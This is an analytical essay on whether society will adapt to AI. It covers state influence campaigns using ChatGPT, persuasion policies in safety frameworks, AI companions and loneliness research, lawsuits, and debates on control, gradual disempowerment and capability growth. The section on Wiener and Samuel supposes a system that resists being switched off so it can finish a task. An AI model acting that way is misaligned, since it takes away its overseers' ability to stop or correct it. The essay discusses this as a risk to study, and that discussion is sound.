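Governments and hired propagandists have used AI for several years, so there is also evidence from outside the laboratory. In May 2024 OpenAI reported on five covert campaigns from Russia, China, Iran and Israel that had used its models, and the findings fit the 2023 forecast well. OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* said the campaigns did not appear to have reached meaningfully larger audiences as a result of using the models. Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* (2024) reported that none scored above 2 on the Breakout Scale, which measures a campaign's impact from 1 to 6. Ben Nimmo, who investigated the campaigns for OpenAI, told Michigan Public (2024) that AI could help propagandists write more and translate better but did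 not solve their main problem, getting credible distribution.

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (8 October 2026) describes two campaigns that got further. In the first, Russian operators tried to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America. They ran a bogus research centre whose local employees apparently did not know whom they were working for. The operators used ChatGPT mostly to write reports to their superiors, and less often to fake leaked documents.

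The operators also said they had impersonated a regional education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding events featuring Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement killed Poles and Jews during the Second World War. A Peruvian outlet reported one event, and a Polish outlet picked it up. A far-right Polish member of the European Parliament then suggested banning entry to people who professed support for Bandera. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) says that OpenAI considered this the widest-reaching operation it had come across, because a politician had responded publicly. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that OpenAI rated it Category 5 on the Breakout Scale.

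In the second campaign, Iranian operators invented seven journalists and pitched articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that about a dozen outlets published or republished nearly 100 of the articles, and that one outlet had almost 2 million Facebook followers. The operators' social media comments attracted few likes or replies. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that AI had helped the operators write convincingly enough for legitimate outlets to publish their work, and that a similar operation would have struggled to do this a few years earlier.

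Both campaigns still had modest reach, and nobody has shown that either changed many people's opinions. The Russian operators took credit for some events they had not caused, so their own reports are unreliable. OpenAI thought the campaigns closely resembled those from before AI. But its investigators can see only the people who use its services, so a propagandist who runs an openly available model on his own computer won't appear in its reports.

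Both campaigns did best when they deceived a few people whom others rely on. The schools trusted what looked like an official message, and the editors trusted a fluent article with a byline. Ordinary readers then had good reason to believe what they read because it came from a source they knew. So even if most readers are hard to fool, that gives little protection when a propagandist only has to fool an editor.

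### How AI developers treat persuasion

The largest AI developers publish frameworks that list the dangerous abilities they will test for before releasing a model. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, tracked persuasion alongside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and the ability to act autonomously. The April 2025 version dropped persuasion and covered only abilities that could cause harm that was severe, measurable, new in kind, and either sudden or impossible to remedy. OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion through its rules for model behavior, a ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of influence operations.

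Google DeepMind, by contrast, added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025, saying the change built on its research into how generative AI can manipulate people. The new threshold covers models that someone could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm on a large scale. A model that reaches such a threshold must undergo a safety review before the company releases it.

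OpenAI's position is closer to Wildavsky's, since it relies on detecting misuse and correcting it afterwards. The company did not justify its decision by saying that people are hard to fool. The fading effects in the experiments and the modest reach of most campaigns give OpenAI's approach some support. Persuasion can clearly be measured, so OpenAI and DeepMind disagree about whether the harm could be severe and whether anyone would notice it in time. Investigators can find a Russian operator who asks ChatGPT to write his monthly report, but they are much less likely to find the kind of unintended influence that Altman described six months after OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion under the framework, because there is no culprit to look for.

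Neither framework covers people who adapt an openly available model themselves. In the 2025 experiments, choosing among draft replies raised the persuasive effect of a small version of Meta's Llama model from about 6 points to about 9, making it at least as persuasive as OpenAI's August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A developer's tests can give early warning of what such models will soon be able to do, but only if the developer is still running them.

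## AI companions: people are wired to care about people

In the 2025 essay where he predicted that people would adapt to AI, Altman also writes that people are "hard-wired to care about other people" and that machines matter little to them. He calls this an important long-term advantage over AI but gives no evidence for it.

The claim could mean that people will prefer human company, so chatbots won't replace friends and partners. It could also mean that people will keep paying for human work when a machine could do it, which would protect some jobs. Altman probably had jobs in mind, because the sentence ends a paragraph about finding new things to do and want. Either prediction can be true without the other, since someone might buy only handmade furniture and still spend every evening talking to a chatbot.

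### Art and writing with an AI label

To test whether people value human work for its own sake, researchers show them the same work and change only who they say made it. In *Humans versus AI*, Bellaiche, Shahi and colleagues (2023) showed 149 people 30 AI-made pictures, each randomly labelled as human-made or AI-made. Participants liked the pictures slightly more when they thought a person had made them, by 0.17 of a standard deviation. The gap was 0.47 for how profound the pictures seemed and 0.61 for how much money they would be worth. *Bias against AI art can enhance perceptions of human creativity* describes a similar experiment with 119 people, in which the AI label also had its largest effect on how expensive the pictures seemed.

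The label must have caused these differences, but the participants may not have been thinking about the artist. When estimating a picture's worth, they may have reasoned that a machine could quickly produce many more. They were also only guessing and spent no money.

Results for writing are mixed. Raj, Berg and Seamans (2023), in *Art-ificial Intelligence*, found that an AI label made no meaningful difference to ratings of short stories but lowered ratings of emotional poems written in the first person. *How Does the Disclosure of AI Assistance Affect the Perceptions of Writing?* (2024) reports that disclosure lowered ratings of both stories and essays. Todasco and Cesare (2026), in *Know Your Author*, had 254 Americans each read one very short story by Anthropic's Claude. Readers who thought a person had written it typically guessed it took about two and a half hours, while those who thought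 AI had written it guessed six minutes. The two groups enjoyed it about equally, but the experiment was too small to detect a slight penalty for AI authorship.

These results may differ partly because Bellaiche's participants saw both labels many times and could compare them, while Todasco and Cesare's readers saw one story with one label or none. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), a study of Amazon reviews, cites earlier research in which people trusted AI-written text less when they believed it was mixed in with human writing. If that is right, human authors would benefit most where shoppers see both kinds of book together, as long as the labels are accurate and people notice them. In Todasco and Cesare's study, 43 of the 300 people recruited could not correctly say whom the label had named as the author a few minutes earlier.

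### Preferring human work and paying for it

A preference for human work protects jobs only if it is strong enough to cover the difference in price. Suppose a couple would value a wedding portrait at $300 if a painter made it and at $200 if AI did. The painter charges $250 and the AI company charges $5. The couple would gain $50 in value by hiring the painter and $195 by using AI, so they choose AI, even though they value the painter's work 50% more. The painter keeps only customers who would pay at least $245 extra for a human portrait.

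Chess is better evidence for Altman's claim than the labelling experiments, because it shows how people actually spend their time and money. Computers have been able to beat the world champion since 1997, yet fans still follow human players and largely ignore tournaments between machines. They want to see what a person can do under pressure. But few people care in the same way whether a person prepares their tax return, and even in chess only a small number of players earn a good living from tournaments.

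### Choosing whom to confide in

People often prefer emotional support from AI when they don't know whether a person or a machine wrote it, although this is where they might be expected to care most about the source. Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026), in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, describe an earlier study in which medical professionals compared doctors' answers on an internet forum with AI answers to the same questions. They preferred the AI answer in 78.6 per cent of 585 comparisons and also found the AI more empathetic. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* reports a similar result even when the human replies came from trained crisis responders.

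Knowing that a reply comes from AI makes it less comforting. In *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025), 6,282 people across nine studies received AI-written replies to their own emotional situations. They found the replies more supportive when they were labeled as written by a person, but less so if they suspected that the person had used AI. The same suspicion could hurt doctors, since *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* reports that people rated advice attributed to "human + AI" no more empathetic or reliable than advice attributed to AI alone.

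*AI can help people feel heard* (2024), by Yin, Jia and Wakslak, compared human and AI replies under both true and false labels. AI replies made people feel more heard, but the AI label made them feel less heard. With accurate labels, these effects roughly cancelled out, and people felt about equally heard by AI and humans.

Wenger and colleagues let people choose between replies from a human and replies from an AI. In the first three of their four studies, participants imagined themselves in situations such as arriving to visit their father and learning that he had died in his sleep, then picked a reply from a deck marked "HUMAN" or one marked "AI". The labels were accurate. In the fourth, participants described events from their own lives and received replies written for them.

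| Study | Participants | Choices that went to a human | Participants who mostly chose AI | AI's lead in ratings, on a 7-point scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined situations, online adults | 152 | 57.1% | 25.0% | 0.89 |
| Imagined situations, students | 196 | 57.8% | 16.3% | 0.83 |
| Imagined situations, selected human replies | 195 | 62.1% | 11.3% | 0.18 |
| Participants' own experiences | 148 | 58.4% | 25.7% | 0.26 |

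People did prefer humans, as Altman would expect, but a preference of about 58 to 42 is weak for something hard-wired. AI's lead in the first two studies also depended heavily on who wrote the human replies. Five undergraduate research assistants had each written 40 sympathetic replies to imaginary strangers, and AI's lead shrank when Wenger and colleagues used carefully selected human replies instead. None of the studies included a friend, who would know the person and could bring them dinner, so they are better evidence about whether a chatbot can replace a stranger on a helpline than a friend or relative.

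### ELIZA and attachment to machines

The other half of Altman's claim, that people don't care much about machines, was already doubtful in the 1960s. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, published the program ELIZA in 1966. Its best-known version imitated a psychotherapist without understanding anything a person typed. It found keywords and turned the person's sentence into a question. If someone typed that they were unhappy, the program might respond with a question about how long they had been unhappy.

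Weizenbaum's secretary had watched him work on the program for months and knew what it was. After a few exchanges with it, she asked him to leave the room. Her reaction suggests that people can respond emotionally to a machine even when they know it is one. A single request for privacy doesn't prove attachment, but Weizenbaum saw enough similar reactions to become a lasting critic of his own field.

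Even if people are born to care about other people, they have to recognise a person by signs such as speech, attention and sympathy. A male robin will attack a tuft of red feathers as though it were a rival, because in nature red feathers nearly always belong to one. Until recently, anything that could hold a conversation was a person. A chatbot that remembers a user's bad week may therefore trigger the same instinct to care about people that Altman expects to protect users from it.

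Many users now feel strongly about particular chatbots. When OpenAI replaced its GPT-4o model with GPT-5 in August 2025, some users complained that they had lost a friend, and within days the company brought the old model back for paying customers. Crossmap News' *Global study finds a third of young people have an AI companion* (2026) describes a survey in 11 countries by Young Life, a Christian youth organisation. More than a third of respondents had an AI companion, and most of those found it easier to confide in than some of their friends or relatives. This may be only weak evidence of attachment, since nearly everyone has a relative they would rather not confide in.

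### Four weeks with ChatGPT

Researchers at OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran one of the largest trials of how regular chatbot conversations affect people. For *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), they asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine combinations of chat mode and topic. The modes were text, a neutral voice and a more expressive, engaging voice. The topics were personal, such as what the person was most grateful for, impersonal, such as how history shaped technology, or the person's own choice.

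Fang and colleagues measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and compulsive use of it. On average, participants ended the month slightly less lonely but socialising slightly less. Every group used a chatbot, so these changes may have had another cause, such as a holiday or a change in the weather during the month.

Random assignment does allow a fair comparison between kinds of chatbot. For a given amount of use, people with either voice, including the engaging one, were a little less lonely and less dependent than people who typed. Personal conversations left people slightly lonelier but less dependent than conversations on topics of their choice. All these differences were small, and those in loneliness were a few hundredths of a point on a scale from 1 to 4.

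More worryingly, people who used ChatGPT for longer each day were lonelier, more dependent and less sociable at the end of the study, even after Fang and colleagues accounted for how they had started. But participants chose how long to talk, so someone whose relationship ended in the second week, for example, might have talked more because they were lonely.

The trial also involved very little conversation. The average participant spent 5.3 minutes a day, or about two and a half hours over the month, and the heaviest user averaged under 28 minutes a day. Most participants had never used a companion app. The trial therefore provides little evidence about a teenager who talks to a favourite character for three hours every night.

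In an exploratory finding that is awkward for Altman, people with a stronger tendency to become attached to others were more likely to be lonely after the four weeks. If that holds up, the people who care most about others are among those a chatbot is most likely to leave lonelier. Fang and colleagues did not design the trial to test this, and the finding needs to be replicated. Four of the eleven researchers worked at OpenAI, and the company deserves some credit for helping to publish unflattering results about its own product. Meta did not do the same with Project Mercury.

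### Can a chatbot relieve loneliness?

Other experiments have found clearer benefits over shorter periods. Julian De Freitas and his colleagues reported in 2025 that talking with an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking with another person, and more than watching YouTube videos. They also found improvements over a week of daily use. In a 2024 study, Bethanie Maples and her colleagues surveyed 1,006 students who used the companion app Replika, and 30 said without prompting that it had stopped them from considering suicide. The survey had no comparison group, and people who had a bad experience may have deleted the app and so been left out. But an isolated person often has no one else to talk to late at night.

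A chatbot that relieves someone's loneliness tonight could still leave them lonelier next year. The psychologist John Cacioppo compared loneliness to hunger, since both are unpleasant feelings that make people look for what they need. Taking the feeling away might give a shy person the confidence to ring a friend, or it might remove their reason for ringing. A week-long trial can't show which will happen, and the answer probably differs from person to person.

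Most young people who use AI companions also have human friends. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports on a Gallup survey of about 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, conducted with a laboratory at Boston Children's Hospital. A third had used AI as a companion, and about 93 per cent had at least one strong in-person friendship. Even if everyone without such a friendship (about 7 per cent) had used an AI companion, nearly four-fifths of companion users would still have had one.

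So far, this supports Altman's first reading. However, those who used AI as a friend were lonelier than those who didn't. Gallup's researchers could not tell whether loneliness had led people to AI, AI had made them lonelier, or something else explained both. The researchers also found that young people with no friendships were particularly likely to lack a trusted adult outside the family. Such a teenager has the most to gain from a sympathetic chatbot, but fewer people who would notice if the conversations went wrong.

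### From percentages to people

Surveys and trials of this size are poorly suited to finding rare but serious harm. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how many users show signs of severe distress or unhealthy attachment in a given week. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time (Zeff, 2025, *OpenAI says over a million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly*), so even a tiny percentage is many people.

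| Possible sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Number of people, out of 800 million |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

Some people show more than one sign, so the total is between 1.2 million and about 3 million. A random survey of 10,000 users would include about seven with signs of psychosis or mania, far too few to study. A company could also truthfully report that nearly all its users were fine.

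The counts are uncertain because OpenAI's detection system makes mistakes. If it wrongly flagged one in every 2,000 healthy users, about 400,000 of the 560,000 apparent cases of psychosis or mania would be false alarms. It also misses people who keep their distress to themselves.

Even perfect counts would not show that ChatGPT had caused the distress. In national surveys, about 1.5 per cent of American adults say they made a suicide plan in the past year. If each of them spent five weeks of the year planning suicide, about 0.14 per cent of adults would be doing so in any given week (1.5 × 5 ÷ 52). That is close to OpenAI's figure, without any chatbot being involved. Five weeks is a guess, and not everybody planning suicide would tell ChatGPT. But any service with 800 million users will have many who are in crisis for reasons unrelated to it.

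OpenAI could test whether the chatbot makes things worse by releasing its next safety update to a random half of users a few weeks early. If the chatbot's replies affect people's distress, users who got the update early should show fewer signs of crisis in later weeks. The company already measures these signs, so the test would take little extra work.

A bad reply can be dangerous to someone who is already ill, whatever caused the distress. In the same October 2025 post, OpenAI reported how often GPT-5 replied as the company wanted in deliberately difficult test conversations. The previous version, which had been on the market for about two months, did so in 27 per cent of conversations about psychosis, mania and similar emergencies, compared with 92 per cent for the new one. The rate rose from 77 to 91 per cent for suicide and self-harm, and from 50 to 97 per cent for emotional reliance.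 These are large improvements, though the clinicians who rated replies for OpenAI agreed with each other only 71 to 77 per cent of the time.

### Design changes, lawsuits and age limits

OpenAI consulted more than 170 clinicians on these changes. Four months after Altman described caring about people as hard-wired, the company was training ChatGPT to encourage users to spend time with other people. It also trained ChatGPT to avoid endorsing delusions, added reminders to take a break during long sessions, and made emotional reliance part of its standard safety tests for new models. A later update gave ChatGPT "safety summaries" to help it recognise risks that become clear only over time, but OpenAI has limited the summaries to self-harm and harm to others.

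Lawsuits had already put pressure on the industry. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI, a service where users talk to invented characters. His mother sued that October, and other families followed. In January 2026 the company and Google, which had licensed its technology, agreed to settle her case and several others. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died in April 2025, sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT, and the company denied responsibility. A court has since combined multiple mental-health cases about ChatGPT into one California proceeding, and OpenAI says the plaintiffs' lawyers intend to file more.

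In November 2025 Character.AI stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters. Researchers could learn a lot by comparing 17-year-olds who lost access with 18-year-olds who kept it, since the two groups are otherwise much alike. A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires companion services to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. At least every three hours, the services must also remind users they know to be minors to take a break and that they are talking to a machine. The reminder to take a break may help, but the other probably does less, since Weizenbaum's secretary knew ELIZA was a program and still wanted to talk to it in private.

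Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" and said it would shut the platform down if it could not find a suitable buyer. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026) reports that Disney had agreed to pay $20 million for a licence to its intellectual property. Investors had valued the company at $1 billion in 2023.

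Character.AI had plenty of devoted users but could not earn enough from them to cover its costs. Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, reports that legal costs contributed to the bankruptcy, but that the company itself said the business was unsustainable even without them. The bankruptcy therefore does not prove that people don't care about machines, or that lawsuits alone can bring down a careless company.

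Creditors and a court would then decide what happened to those users' companions, a risk that human friendship doesn't carry. When it filed, the company expected to complete the sale by the end of November or early December. It kept the service running in the meantime and reminded users they could export their data or delete their accounts.

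## Advanced AI: society will adapt and people will stay in control

The natural-resilience argument becomes much broader when applied to advanced AI. Its supporters predict that society will adapt to whatever the technology does and that people will stay in control of it. Each prediction needs its own evidence, because people can adapt to things they don't control, as the inhabitants of an occupied country do.

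### Wiener and Samuel

The mathematician Norbert Wiener founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960), he argued against the popular belief that a machine can do nothing original and that people can therefore always step in and change what it does. His counterexample was an IBM checkers program that learned from its past games. After 10 to 20 hours of practice, it could beat the man who programmed it, and tricks that had once worked against it might fail.

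Wiener worried mainly that a machine could act faster than people can understand what it is doing, so that their criticism might come too late to matter. He compared the problem to ataxia, in which a patient's muscles work but he falls over because he can't sense where his limbs are. Similarly, someone may have an off switch and not know that it is time to use it. Wiener imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose unsold bottles bankrupt the owner before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

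Arthur Samuel, who had written the checkers program, replied in *Science* that September. "A machine is not a genie, it does not work by magic," he wrote, in a passage quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*. He argued that a machine has no will, and that any intentions it seems to have are either the programmer's or subsidiary ones derived from those by the programmer's rules.

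Samuel's argument is a good answer to the idea that machines will rebel, which Wiener encouraged by comparing them to clever Greek slaves who dominated their Roman masters. It doesn't answer the example of the bottle factory, which has no will and does exactly what its owner asked. Samuel's subsidiary intentions can also cause trouble. A system told to finish a project might try to stop people from switching it off, because it couldn't finish if they did, even though nobody told it to protect itself.

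Two decades later, in *The Future of Automatic Machinery* (1981), Samuel wrote that Wiener had developed "an almost paranoid obsession" with automation and that his fears had proved largely unjustified. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new* likewise presents Wiener as an early alarmist whose prophecies didn't come true. Twenty years without most of the harms he feared are reasonable evidence about the computers of those years. But Samuel also pointed out that in 1952 Wiener had been complacent, partly because he thought computers would always be severely limited compared with the brain, and that he had not foreseen how fast they would improve. Reassurance based on the limits of current machines may soon become outdated in the same way.

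Something like the bottle factory later happened at Knight Capital, an American trading firm. On 1 August 2012 its software began sending millions of unintended orders to the stock market, and the firm lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes, according to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Knight's staff could intervene but didn't understand the fault, and they made things worse by removing new code from the servers where it was working properly. The loss nearly destroyed the firm but not the stock market. Wiener's mechanism is therefore real, but the damage depends on how much a machine controls.

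### Brown and Duguid's answer to Bill Joy

Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, revived these fears in a 2000 article in *Wired*. He worried that future robots, engineered organisms and microscopic machines would be able to copy themselves, so a single mistake could spread out of control. He proposed that scientists give up some kinds of research.

John Seely Brown, a former head of Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, and the historian Paul Duguid replied in *Don't Count Society Out* (2001). They agreed that self-replication was a serious problem but accused technological prophets of tunnel vision for looking at where a technology is heading and leaving out the society that develops and uses it. In *Technology, Society, and the Future*, Brown called the relationship between technology and society a "co-evolutionary game" because each changes the other.

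In *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists*, Brown and Duguid recall that enthusiasts in the 1950s expected a nuclear power plant in every home, while pessimists expected a nuclear apocalypse. Neither happened. They add that genetically modified food seemed unstoppable until protests and consumer boycotts put its makers on the defensive.

Brown and Duguid were right that forecasts often fail because they ignore society. But society changed the course of genetically modified food because some people were alarmed and organised against it. Whether or not their alarm was justified, the case doesn't show that a society will steer a technology when its members assume everything will work out. If too many people make that assumption, they may do less of the work needed for a good outcome.

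Brown and Duguid also thought robots were badly handicapped because they had no social life from which to learn language and common sense. That was a reasonable judgement about the robots of 2000, but like Wiener's in 1952, it depended on a limitation that engineers later found a way around. Language models have learned a good deal of language and common sense from what people write.

Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* applies the idea of social shaping to AI. It criticises public figures for describing AI as an independent force, as if people could do no more than adjust their behaviour and put up guardrails. This is also a useful criticism of some optimists, because people who are told to adapt to a technology may not ask who chose it.

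### Altman, Andreessen, and Narayanan and Kapoor

The best-known forecast that society will adapt to AI is in Altman's 2025 essay. He writes that people are "capable of adapting to almost anything" and that, "if history is any guide", they will take up new tools quickly. As evidence, he says most people are already used to AI after some initial shock, having gone from amazement that it could write a beautiful paragraph to wondering when it would write a novel. He expects living through the coming changes to feel "impressive but manageable".

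Getting used to AI changes how people feel about it, and this can happen even if nobody has dealt with the dangers. The changes have continued since he wrote. *We are not 'in the singularity' with AI* (Mapping Ignorance, 2026) reports that Altman said on a podcast in July 2026, "We are now, like, in the singularity". The singularity usually means a point at which technology advances so fast that nobody can predict what follows, so history would be an unreliable guide at that point.

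Altman, however, relies on alignment rather than adaptability to keep people in control. He proposes first solving the alignment problem, which he defines as guaranteeing that AI systems act towards what people collectively want in the long term. Only then would he concentrate on making superintelligence cheap and widely available. In describing this second step, he writes that "Society is resilient, creative, and adapts quickly." Quoting that sentence alone leaves out the condition that alignment be solved first. Nobody has yet solved it, although OpenAI and its competitors continue to release more capable systems.

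The essay also gives an example of people failing to resist a technology. Altman calls social media feeds misaligned AI because they exploit something in the brain that overrides people's long-term preferences. If feeds can do that, people's inborn weaknesses may matter as much as their inborn strengths when they face more capable systems.

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen is more dismissive of the danger. His 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World* largely repeats Samuel's argument that AI is code that people build, own and control. He says AI has no reason to want to kill anyone because it did not evolve by fighting for survival. He regards the fear as another moral panic and asks those who hold it for a testable hypothesis. That is a fair request, but his confidence that people will stay in control needs a test too, since Knight Capital lost control of software it had built and owned.

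Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor offer a more careful case for optimism in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI to electricity, which took decades to transform the economy. Inventing a method, turning it into a useful product and getting organisations to change how they work are separate steps, and the last is usually slow. Factories gained little from electric motors until their owners reorganised production around them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly where mistakes are most dangerous, partly because of regulation, and this slow spread would give society time to respond.

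Narayanan and Kapoor don't think people need to be smarter than an AI system to control it. Engineers already limit what software can access, monitor it, and build in mechanisms that stop it when something goes wrong. They also want governments to build resilience through measures such as better reporting of AI incidents, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in public agencies. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose confining powerful AI to a few companies, partly because that would create single points of failure.

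Narayanan and Kapoor therefore see resilience as a result of policy. Their optimism depends mainly on AI spreading slowly, and people can check whether it does as it happens. They distinguish between trying a tool and reorganising work around it, which is their answer to the objection that ChatGPT already has hundreds of millions of users. A law firm whose staff occasionally ask a chatbot for help has changed much less than one that lets AI run its cases. This answer doesn't cover harms that require no change in an organisation, such as a chatbot's bad response to a suicidal teenager.

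### How people could lose control gradually

People could also lose control without a dramatic failure. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and his colleagues argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people's participation. Employers have to attract workers, and governments need people to pay taxes, run offices and serve in armies. If AI takes over these roles, institutions have less reason to serve people.

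Suppose a government gets 80 per cent of its revenue from taxes on wages. A month-long general strike would cut off most of its income for that month, so it has to take workers seriously. If 80 per cent instead came from companies run mostly by AI, and 10 per cent from wages, the same strike would cost it a tenth of that month's income. Workers could still vote, but they would have lost another way to put pressure on the government.

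Kulveit and colleagues think losing control in one area would make losses in others worse. Companies that grow rich from AI could lobby for favourable laws, while AI-made news and entertainment could change what voters want. Each step might look sensible. For example, a manager who insists on making every decision herself may lose business to a competitor who lets AI decide, so she adapts by delegating too, and that adaptation is part of how people lose control.

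The theory is speculative, and political influence may not depend so heavily on work. Pensioners in rich democracies are influential although most no longer have jobs. Oil-producing states offer some support for the theory, since their governments often depend less on taxes and can more easily ignore their citizens. But Norway remained a democracy after it found oil, probably because it already had strong democratic institutions. This suggests that countries can prevent disempowerment, but that they should strengthen their institutions before their governments come to rely less on citizens' taxes.

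In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), Jamie Bernardi and his colleagues propose a framework for doing such work deliberately. They argue that controlling who develops AI becomes harder as more people are able to build it, and that restrictions also block useful applications. They define adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a given AI ability that has spread to a given extent. Society can try to avoid harmful uses, defend itself so that they do less damage, and remedy the damage that still occurs.

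In an example with invented numbers, criminals plan 100 AI-assisted cyberattacks on hospitals a year, each of which would do $1 million of damage if it succeeded. Tougher policing deters 30, better security blocks 80 per cent of the other 70, and good backups halve the damage from the 14 that succeed. The annual damage falls from $100 million to $7 million. But if cheaper AI lets criminals plan ten times as many attacks, and the measures work as well as before, the damage rises to $70 million. Bernardi and colleagues therefore describe adaptation as a repeated cycle of finding risks, working out responses and putting them into practice.

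Their framework also covers people losing control to AI decision-makers, which is harder to remedy than a cyberattack. A hospital can restore its files from a backup, but people who have permanently lost control of a system can't use that system to repair the damage. They would have to depend much more on avoidance and defence working the first time.

### What experts told Elon University

Many technology experts think resilience to AI will take organised effort. For *Building a Human Resilience Infrastructure for the AI Age* (2026), Janna Anderson and Lee Rainie of Elon University surveyed experts between December 2025 and February 2026. They invited more than 4,000, and 386 answered at least part of the questionnaire. The great majority wanted a coordinated "resilience infrastructure" led by institutions, and most said that individual grit and adapting after the fact would not be enough.

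Asked to imagine AI playing a much larger role in people's lives, about half of the respondents expected people to be somewhat to very resilient, while 45 per cent thought they would be only a little resilient or not resilient at all. Some of the experts who expect people to cope must also want institutions to help them, and the two views are consistent.

Anderson and Rainie say that the canvass was not scientific and did not use a random sample. Fewer than one in ten of the people they invited took part, and those worried about AI may have been more likely to answer. So the percentages can't show what experts in general believe, let alone whether they are right. The reasons respondents gave are more useful than the count. Many expected most people to accept AI's influence passively and so feel no need to be resilient. If these respondents are right, a lack of complaints would be poor evidence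 that people are still in control.

Thierer, the critic of precautionary regulation, also contributed to the report, predicting that AI would prove once again that people can overcome new challenges "because we possess such remarkable coping capabilities". This is close to a pure statement of the natural-resilience argument. It doesn't specify which capability will deal with which danger, or how quickly, so it is hard to say what would prove it wrong. Other respondents described resilience that people would have to learn. They wanted schools to strengthen people's "psychological immune system" by teaching them how technologies shape their goals and values.

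### The speed of AI and the speed of evidence

Past adaptation took time, so the argument depends partly on how much time people have to adapt to AI. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person, then estimates the length at which a model succeeds half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimate that this length doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would grow roughly tenfold in a year (12 ÷ 3.6 ≈ 3.3 doublings).

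The Surgeon General's inquiry into television violence took just over 34 months, from Senator Pastore's request to the release of the report. At METR's rate, the length of tasks AI models can do would double about nine and a half times in that period. If models could do one-hour tasks at the time of the request, they would be doing tasks of about 750 hours, or nearly 19 working weeks, by the time the report came out. Television changed much less over those three years, so the committee's findings were still about roughly the same technology.

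Nobody knows whether the trend will last that long. A small error in the doubling time would also make a large difference, since a doubling time of 4 months instead of 3.6 would reduce the increase to about 390-fold. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human completion times, which changed the doubling time by less than 10 per cent. The task lengths were less certain, and one plausible kind of error could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

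Equal proportional increases in task length don't make tasks harder for AI by equal amounts. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI. Progressing from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier for AI than progressing from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

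The tasks are also better defined than most work. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, they come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and have clear success criteria that a computer can check. The human completion times are closer to a new hire's than to those of someone who already knows the project. A model that succeeds on half of two-hour tasks may still fail some of them every time. GPT-5, at about that level, always solved around a third of the tasks of similar length, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

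METR's November update added more open-ended work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models were weaker on tasks that require judgement. METR asked the models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Kapoor said he was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks.

Progress on real work may be much slower than the trend suggests. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's measure with data that OpenAI and Google have published on their internal AI research tasks. One extrapolation gave the best models a task length of 26.7 hours at an 80 per cent success rate on 1 September. Naam calculates that this was 133 times OpenAI's internal estimate, which works out at about 12 minutes. The comparison leaves out Anthropic,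 which has released less data and may be further ahead.

Evidence from inside Anthropic also suggests that progress is speeding up. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises an earlier METR report on the company. The report estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the increase. So even if models handle only short pieces of messy work, they may already be shortening the time society has to respond.

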